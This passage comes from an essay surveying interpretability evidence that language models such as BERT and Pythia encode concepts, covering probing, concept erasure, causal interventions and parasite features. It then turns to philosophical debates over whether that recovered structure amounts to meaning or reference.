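These accuracies are high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while the random control lowered it only to 57.5. A finding that a model does not use a property therefore applies to the task and layer tested.

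Deletion can also remove too much information. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with more precise methods. One of them, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about a property, and here it had to delete at most 45 directions. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy after each deletion, compared with 94.1 without any.

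| Property removed | Repeated classifiers | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With the older method, random deletion did more damage than deleting grammatical information in two of the three cases, so the large drops are not evidence that BERT uses grammar. With LEACE, deleting grammatical relations has an effect of about 7 points instead of 85, but this is still much larger than the control's effect.

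When removing a concept makes a model's predictions worse, how they change matters too. After "The man with the children", a model might assign a probability of 99 per cent to *is* and 1 per cent to *are*. If the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb, removing that information from its state should make the two words about equally likely (Harding, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, 2023). A shift to *was* and *were* would also make the predictions worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model uses number.

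Changing an encoded property allows a more specific prediction than deleting it. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), the experimenters altered BERT's encoding of whether a word is inside a relative clause, and BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs changed as English grammar predicts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that such interventions provide strong but incomplete evidence that language models represent syntax.

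### What the training loss adds

Another approach is to test whether the loss is sensitive to the directions that encode a concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compute the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to a layer's vectors, which shows how small changes in each direction would affect the loss. They then measure what share of the squared gradient lies in the subspace a probe uses.

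In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random direction captures 1/2,000 of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's direction captures four times that average, its score is log₂ 4 = 2. If the direction of a probe trained on random labels captures twice the average, its score is log₂ 2 = 1. The Concept Energy is the first score minus the second, which here is 1.

Wang and colleagues followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models. Concept Energy reached its first peak before decodability rose most steeply for 11 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But this order depends on how they timed Concept Energy. The step at which half of the total had accumulated came before the steepest rise in decodability for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

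Wang and colleagues' comparisons with behaviour show that decodability can come before the matching behaviour or outlast it. For agreement between subject and verb in the smaller model, decodability rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, but accuracy on grammatical test sentences rose fastest only around step 1,414. The same model's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but word frequency remained just as decodable. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept, because it measures only the sensitivity of the loss.

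### How an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason

Many intervention studies use causal abstraction, in which the experimenter starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. The experimenter learns a map from a layer's vector to new coordinates, copies the value of one coordinate from one text's vector into another's, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

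If the map can be any invertible function, nearly every algorithm fits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks that give different inputs different vectors, can produce every output from every layer, and meet some milder conditions. Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table that sends each swap to a vector that produces the required output.

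They also trained such maps for the task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is *Juana*. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly, although they can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

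Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative. The linear identifiability theorem also supports this restriction for context vectors, because if one model passes a linear test, every equivalent model does too.

But linear maps can also mislead, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a layer's vector has two numbers. The first is −1 for *man* and 1 for *woman*, and no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb, with *is* for negative values and *are* for positive ones. "The man next to the counter" has the vector (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with *woman* has (1, −0.5). Suppose we then copy the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the woman's vector to the man's. The difference between the vectors is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the man's vector becomes (0, 0.5) and the model continues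 with *are*. The subject's gender doesn't control whether the verb is singular or plural, either in English or in this model, but the experiment seems to show that it does.

Sutter and colleagues found such a parasite feature for gender and verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a free linear map of just two coordinates. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B when testing whether the model stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers, a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. Copying this variable from "18 and 11" to "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81, and with the right map such swaps usually worked. But deleting the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the subspace, but not proof, because other parts of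 the network may have compensated.

In the two-number example, applying the gender probe (1, 0) to the vector that controls the verb, (0, 1), gives zero, which reveals the problem. If the model used gender to choose the verb, ordinary differences in gender would move its vectors in the direction that controls the verb.

### Whether the state can be wrong

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but we don't say that the tree has a concept of age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish information from representation. Representation requires that a system use a state according to what the state is about. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes the two by the possibility of error, since only a representation can be false.

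Probe accuracy cannot capture this difference. *Use and usability* (2026) considers someone wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. That person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so only the way the person uses those states shows that they are mistaken.

Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. To test the third criterion, we find an input on which the model fails and change the pattern so that probes for the property give the correct answer, while leaving other properties unchanged. If the original pattern caused the error, the output should improve. In Harding's example, a model judges "John danced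 waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats *waltzes* as a verb. If so, changing the pattern so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

The four-word model shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose a passage is about a queen, but the context vector is (1, 0.5), which makes *king* the most likely next word and gives *queen* a probability of 0.087. Changing the gender coordinate from 1 to −1 raises this probability to 0.644 and lowers the loss from 2.44 to 0.44. This improvement alone proves little, because any change to the vector that makes *queen* more likely would also lower the loss. A convincing correction would also change a later *his* to *her* and leave the passage's tense and topic unchanged.

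Giulianelli and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2018 on a recurrent language model. They used a probe for the subject's number to adjust the model's internal state as it read a sentence, and the model then chose the correct verb form more often.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that a test for representation does not need to include error, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure on its own. This is reasonable as a point about explanation, but the correction test is still useful in practice because, unlike a probe that merely correlates with the right answers, it makes a prediction about the model's failures.

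### Whether the concept combines with others

"Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is an animal", but negation reverses the direction, so "Rex is not an animal" implies "Rex is not a dog". A model that has learned how *dog* relates to *animal* should be able to use this relation in both cases. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested this in BERT by exchanging internal vectors between examples. The exchange should leave the answer unchanged if the two vectors represent the same relation and reverse it if they represent opposite relations. This prediction held for every exchange within some groups of more than 20 examples. If exchanges had random effects, the expected number of such groups would be below 10⁻⁸. However, the result covers only these groups.

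In the grid world, no training program had more than ten actions, yet probes trained on the states after actions 6 to 10 also recovered states from outside that range better than the altered labels would allow. So the model's encoding of the robot's state extends to some situations that were not in its training data.

Other evidence suggests that a concept can be less general than its name implies. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes experiments in which BERT encoded grammatical number in different subspaces for nouns and verbs. An intervention on noun number in BERT might therefore have no effect on verbs, even though grammar books treat singular and plural as one distinction that applies to both.

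### What philosophers require for having a concept

The least demanding requirement for having a concept is that the model sorts cases correctly. Probes tested on new examples, with control tasks, provide relevant evidence, but they show only that someone could sort the cases using the model's vectors. Testing whether the model itself sorts them also requires interventions.

Robert Brandom argues in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) that having a concept means knowing what follows from applying it and what rules it out. Sorting is not enough, because a parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things without knowing that they are coloured or that they are not green. The exchange experiment with negation bears most directly on this requirement. For gender, a comparable experiment would change a character's gender in the model's state and check whether pronouns, titles and family relations all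 change with it.

Gareth Evans added the *generality constraint* in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that the queen is tall and that the bridge is old must also be able to think that the queen is old and that the bridge is tall. On this view, a concept is an ability that the thinker can use in every suitable combination. Tests on new combinations give evidence about whether a model meets the constraint, but no finite set of them can establish that it does. The separate codes for noun and verb number are evidence that BERT does not meet it, unless later layers bring the two together.

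Jerry Fodor denied that having a concept requires making any particular inferences. In *Concepts* (1998), he held that a state is a concept of dogs because of a lawful connection between the state and dogs. None of the tests above directly tests for this connection, because they change the text or the vectors but not the world. If every dog disappeared and people kept writing as before, a text-trained model would be in the same states. Misrepresentation tests come closest because they need a standard of correctness, but the experimenter's labels provide that standard.

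### Yes, no or to a degree

Daniel Dennett gives a deflationary account of belief in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), on which a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them. On this account, the system would also have the concepts in those beliefs. Ned Block had already described a counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. We can predict its behaviour in Dennett's way, but it has no internal states that function as concepts.

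A functional view avoids this objection by also requiring the right internal organisation. Harding notes that Piantadosi and Hill (2022) take this view of language models, on which a state's content depends on its role in the system. Interventions are the natural evidence for such roles, but arguably they do not yet identify roles reliably, since the parasite feature for carrying a one also seemed to have the right role.

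Donald Davidson's argument in *Rational Animals* (1982) supports the view that a model can lack a concept that is decodable from its state. He held that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false, and that this understanding comes from communicating with others about a shared world. A correction experiment shows that the experimenter can find an error in a model's state, but not that the model understands error. Critics reply that this standard seems too strict because it also denies beliefs to dogs and babies. Davidson accepted that animals lack beliefs, so the example of dogs will persuade only people who are more confident that dogs have beliefs than that his theory is correct.

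Elisabeth Camp takes a more gradual view in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009). She requires that a thinker be able to recombine many, though not necessarily all, of its representational abilities, and to use them when the things they represent are absent. A system can meet both conditions to varying degrees. *Use and usability* similarly distinguishes levels of representation, the lowest of which is carrying information. In Harding's framework, the evidence for a representation comes in degrees, whether or not representation itself does.

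It is better to report the requirements separately, because a single scale could hide differences in kind. Sorting accurately, for example, does not establish a connection with dogs. For grammatical number in BERT, the evidence for sorting and use is fairly strong, and the evidence for generality is mixed. The experiments do not test for a connection with how many things there are in the world.

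## Judging whether the recovered structure amounts to meaning

Suppose a claim about a gender direction has passed every test so far. Separately trained models share the direction, it works for new words, the models use it to choose pronouns, and any swap of words would change the text statistics. It would still be unclear whether the models have the meanings of *male* and *female* or only a pattern in how people use these words. The answer depends on what meaning is, which philosophers dispute.

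### Who names the variables

No identifiability theorem specifies what a concept such as gender means. The theorem of Marconato and colleagues relates one model's vectors to another's and has no concept variables. Liu and colleagues include concept variables, but a variable c enters their proof only through probabilities such as p(c), p(x|c) and p(y|c). Anything with the same probabilities would also satisfy the theorem, and renaming the variable "dryness" or "variable 7" would not change the proof. The name "gender" comes from a person who saw which words go with each value and recognised the pattern.

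An extreme choice of c shows how little the theorem requires. Let the hidden variable be the next token itself. The equation p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c) then holds for any text whatsoever, even random strings. The next token reveals c completely, so ε is zero and the linear formula is exact. It becomes

f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x)

which is true of every softmax model by construction. The theorem therefore holds for a variable that nobody would call a concept. To apply it to human concepts, we need separate evidence that those concepts, and not other variables with suitable probabilities, helped to produce the text.

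A researcher who finds *king* and *actor* at one end of a direction and *queen* and *actress* at the other has good reason to call the direction gender. But the researcher relies on knowing English to do so, and theories of meaning disagree about whether the model needs anything like that knowledge for its structure to count as meaning.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Stamps could be made of glass or larger than a house, so nobody learns the concept by surveying all possible stamps. Some meaningful phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing. Piantadosi and Hill therefore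 treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters more for some words than for others.

On this view, recovering a concept up to relabelling can be enough. If a variable is related to pronouns, titles and family words in the way gender is, then it is gender, whatever we call it. Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal such roles because people's concepts helped to produce it, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who in 1980 reconstructed the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a one-dimensional signal. The standard theorems behind this method apply to deterministic systems and guarantee recovery only up to a change of coordinates, which may be nonlinear. The analogy therefore shows that a simple signal can contain a lot of hidden structure, but it doesn't show that text contains enough to recover people's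 concepts.

The linear identifiability theorem creates a difficulty for the version of the role theory that defines roles by similarity. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity, such as whether words that people judge to be alike have nearby vectors. But a model's predictions do not determine which of its vectors are near each other. In the first of the two equivalent four-word models, the words nearest *king* are *queen* and *man*, while in the second they are *man* and *woman*. On this version of the theory, *king* therefore has different meanings in two models that always make the same predictions. A role theorist could accept this or define roles by relations that all equivalent models share, such as which log-odds change together.

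*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that role theories have traditionally also required sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. This requirement fits the theorem better, because if one model makes "Rex is an animal" more likely after "Rex is a dog", every model with the same predictions does too.

Two concepts can also have the same role if we consider too few relations. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. AND gives TRUE only when both inputs are TRUE. If we exchange TRUE and FALSE throughout, we get OR, which gives FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. Someone who saw only the unlabelled truth tables of both symbols could not tell which was AND. The role has to include something more, such as the fact that people mostly assert what they believe to be true.

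### Meaning as a link to things

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use e to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation.

Their best-known example is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages that two English speakers send each other. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it could not pick either out from a set of objects or follow instructions for building a coconut catapult.

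We can restate Bender and Koller's argument in terms of identifiability, with the pairs (e, i) as the unknown parameter and the frequency of each expression as the only data. The two communities that use the same four words for opposite animals have different pairs but produce the same text, so Bender and Koller are right that more text would not help. Their conclusion holds even without a symmetry, because an asymmetry in the text helps only someone who also knows something about the world.

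They go too far, however, in saying that text contains no information about which things speakers refer to. For example, they expect a model trained on English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photos to fail at questions about what is in a picture. But in a similar setting, Schnaus and colleagues successfully matched class names to pictures without labelled pairs, for small, well-chosen sets of classes. Text therefore contains some information about what its words refer to, although a learner also needs the pictures to use it.

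Bender and Koller accept that language models learn something valuable, which they call a reflection of meaning. They also accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with suitable information about the world.

### Reference through the history of a word

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that speakers can refer to a thing without contact with it or accurate beliefs about it. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not refer to anyone, because unlike Luke they don't belong to a community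 whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

The text that trains a language model has a history of the same kind. If this history is enough for reference, it does not matter whether the model's vectors are identifiable. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss, the liquid that people on an imaginary planet call *water* looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have written the same texts about different liquids. Two models trained on those texts could have identical vectors, yet *water* would refer to a different liquid in each. Bender and Koller argue that models lack a link to the world and so do not learn meaning, whereas an externalist can say that the history of the words supplies this link.

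Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends mainly on whether a model belongs to the relevant speech community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that language models have the right kinds of intentions, and argues that neither deference to other speakers nor conceptual roles can replace them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that a model's text can inherit meaning from human text, much as a photocopy does. They also raise a problem for this idea, since models sometimes seem to introduce a new name for a new thing, and such a name has no earlier human use to inherit its reference from.

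The externalist argument also applies to words rather than vectors. A gender direction in a model has no history of use in a speech community before a researcher names it, so someone could accept that *queen* in a model's output refers to queens and still doubt that the direction represents gender. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives internal directions a limited role in reference. It treats steerable emotion directions as evidence that models turn patterns from human language into internal structure, but not as proof that models refer as people do.

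### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the things we do not perceive. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members in one correspond to related members in the other. One of Newman's examples is a circle of four people in which each person knows exactly two of the others.

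Saying that acquaintance arranges a group of people in a circle is informative, but saying only that *some* relation does is not, because we can always define one by listing the pairs we want. We can define a relation with any structure in this way, on any collection with the right number of members. Someone who knows only that the world has a certain structure therefore knows little more than how many things there are.

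Newman argued that refusing to count a list of pairs as a real relation does not solve the problem. Once the things have names, we can find a real but trivial relation with the required structure, such as having names from different alphabets. Allowing only important relations does not help either, because we would have to judge their importance knowing only which things they connect. Scholars usually read Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as a concession, although Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) that a crucial "not" is missing from the text.

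Newman made an exception for the structure that a "given, definite, relation" produces, and this exception covers what language models learn about text. The relation is which words predict which others, and we can measure it. For example, there are 19,958,400 ways to place the twelve months around a circle if we ignore where the circle starts and which way it runs. The months' co-occurrence in Wikipedia could have fitted any of these orders or none, so finding that it fits the calendar is a substantial discovery about text. *Is Structure Not Enough* argues more generally that claims about structure can still be informative.

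The objection still applies to claims about the world. Something in the world trivially has the structure of the month vectors, since any twelve objects, such as a dozen eggs, would do. To say that the vectors match the actual months, we have to specify the relation between the months, which is that one follows another in time. We cannot learn from the vectors alone that this is the relevant relation. Concept variables have the same problem. Some hidden variable trivially satisfies Liu and colleagues' equation, because the next token always does. Saying that the variable is gender adds information, but that information comes from the person who names it.

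### Natural properties and linear codes

Putnam's permutation argument extends the worry to language by showing that we can reassign the referents of all our words in a coordinated way without making any true sentence false. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what we think about them. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green until 2030 and blue afterwards. He held that the best interpretation of a language balances making people's sentences true against giving their words natural referents.

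This is also an answer to Newman, because following in time is a more natural relation than an arbitrary list of pairs. Melia and Saatsi tried to answer him with claims about physical necessity, without restricting which relations count. Yudell, in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their solution needs the restriction after all, and that natural properties may be indispensable. But naturalness does not remove every ambiguity. If we move all the month names along by one place, they still refer to equally natural periods with the same relation between them. So Lewis's reply can help connect the circle with time, but it can't determine which point is January.

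A preference for linear codes might do something similar inside a model. In the four-word model, a linear classifier can read "royalty" but not "match", which could be a reason to count royalty as the real concept.

How much such a preference excludes depends on the number of words and dimensions. There are 16 ways to label each of the four words yes or no, and a linear classifier can produce 14 of them, all except match and its opposite. It can therefore also produce labels such as "is *king*" and "is anything but *woman*". With five binary concepts, a separate coordinate for each and one word for every combination, linear classifiers can produce only 94,572 of about 4.3 billion possible labellings, or about one in 45,000.

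Real models have far more dimensions, so a linear classifier can easily fit a short list of words. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, it can produce any labelling of up to 4,097 words, unless their vectors happen to be affinely dependent. Fitting such a classifier is therefore hardly more informative than defining a relation by listing pairs, unless the classifier also works on new words.

Linearity also differs from naturalness because it depends on the text and the softmax, whereas Lewis's natural properties do not depend on how anyone speaks. For example, a passage's quotation-mark style is linearly readable, but few philosophers would call it a natural property. A linear code is therefore better evidence of which distinctions affect people's choice of words than of which are natural. It could still be indirect evidence of naturalness if people tend to write about natural properties.

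### Structure that a model uses

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) addresses the same problem without relying on natural properties. Williams cites Newman and agrees that structural matches are too common to establish representation by themselves, but adds that a match must explain why the system succeeds. For example, the distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

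This account suggests a test for a question that identifiability theorems leave open, though it doesn't mention the theorems. A model's vectors may match the world only because they match text statistics, which match the world. Williams proposes taking cases where the world and the text statistics differ, and changing the vectors to fit one or the other more closely. For example, *Australia* may occur more often with *Sydney* than with its capital, *Canberra*. If moving the vectors towards the true relation between countries and capitals improved the model's predictions more than moving them towards the word statistics, this would be evidence that the model uses the vectors' match with the world.

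Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such a test. They shifted two language models' internal vectors for cities away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming a city's country. As Williams points out, they did not compare this with the effect of changing how well the vectors fit word statistics, so we can't tell whether the models relied on the match with coordinates or the match with word statistics.

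What counts as success also depends on training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone had heard about it yet. *Warsaw* would still be the most likely next word after "The capital of Poland is", so a model trained only to predict text would succeed by predicting it. Williams argues that a model trained further on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness can have the task of giving true answers, and that model would fail if it answered *Warsaw*. The identifiability theorems cover only the prediction task, so they may leave out the part of training that most strongly rewards a chat model for tracking the world.

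### One circle, several verdicts

Suppose a model trained on a northern community's texts has month vectors that form a circle in calendar order, with *snow* more likely near *January* and *beach* more likely near *July*. A southern community uses a calendar shifted by half a year, so its *January* refers to our July and is also cold. If the southern community writes exactly the same texts and trains a model with the same procedure and random seed, the two models will be identical, even though the communities use *January* for opposite parts of the Earth's orbit.

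On a role theory, *January* has largely the same meaning in both models because in each it is the cold first month, followed by *February* and six months away from *July*. Piantadosi and Hill could add that the models lack the parts of the role that come from perception, such as how cold weather feels. They think meaning can become richer by degrees, so they would not conclude that the word is meaningless.

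For Bender and Koller, neither model has learned what *January* means, because neither could tell which month it is by looking out of a window. The links to weather words would make that meaning easier to learn. A learner given a year of temperature records and told that *snow* goes with cold could correctly match *January* to the cold part of the year in both communities. With the circle alone, the learner would have 24 equally good ways to match the names to the months.

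An externalist would say that the northern model's *January* refers to January and the southern model's *January* refers to July, if each model counts as a member of its community. This would be true even if the vectors formed no circle, just as Luke can refer to Peano with almost no correct information about him.

| View | What the model has | What it lacks or what remains open | If the circle were missing |
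|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning is a conceptual role | Part of the meaning of *January*, the same in both communities | The parts of the role that text does not contain | The model might lack some of the meaning |
| Meaning is a link to things | A useful reflection of the meaning | The meaning itself, until other data connect the words to actual months | Connecting them would be harder |
| Words refer through their history | A word that refers to a different month in each community | Whether the model belongs to the community, and what its vectors represent | The word would refer to the same month as before |
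| A structural match must explain success | Possibly a representation of the actual months | Whether the model uses a match with the months or only with text statistics | There would be no match of this kind to use |

### Which disagreements are about the theorems

People who disagree about whether the recovered structure amounts to meaning can accept the same mathematics. They can use proofs and measurements to check whether predictions determine vectors up to a linear map, whether the error in the log-posterior formula is small, and whether the months form a circle, because the answers don't depend on a theory of meaning.

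Piantadosi and Hill also agree with Bender and Koller about much of what the octopus can do. They accept that it could not find a coconut, and describe this as a missing part of its conceptual role. Bender and Koller accept that text-trained models learn something about how words are related, but they do not call it meaning. This part of the dispute is about how to use the word "meaning", so a better theorem would not settle it.

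Researchers have aligned word vectors from different languages without data on which words correspond. Piantadosi and Hill cite this as evidence that models capture the relations that matter for meaning. Bender and Koller say that if translation systems trained without paired texts became as accurate as those trained with them, this would seem to contradict their view, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Such a result could therefore support either side, depending on whether one thinks translation requires understanding.

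Other disagreements are about the model itself rather than the theorems or the word "meaning". They concern whether the model draws the right inferences, has intentions of the relevant kind, or succeeds because its vectors match the world. Philosophers may have to clarify some of these questions before anyone can test them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Pavlick's view that researchers should study models' internal representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding requires, rather than rely on thought experiments alone. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Researchers could disagree on that question even if they agreed about everything such a model can do.
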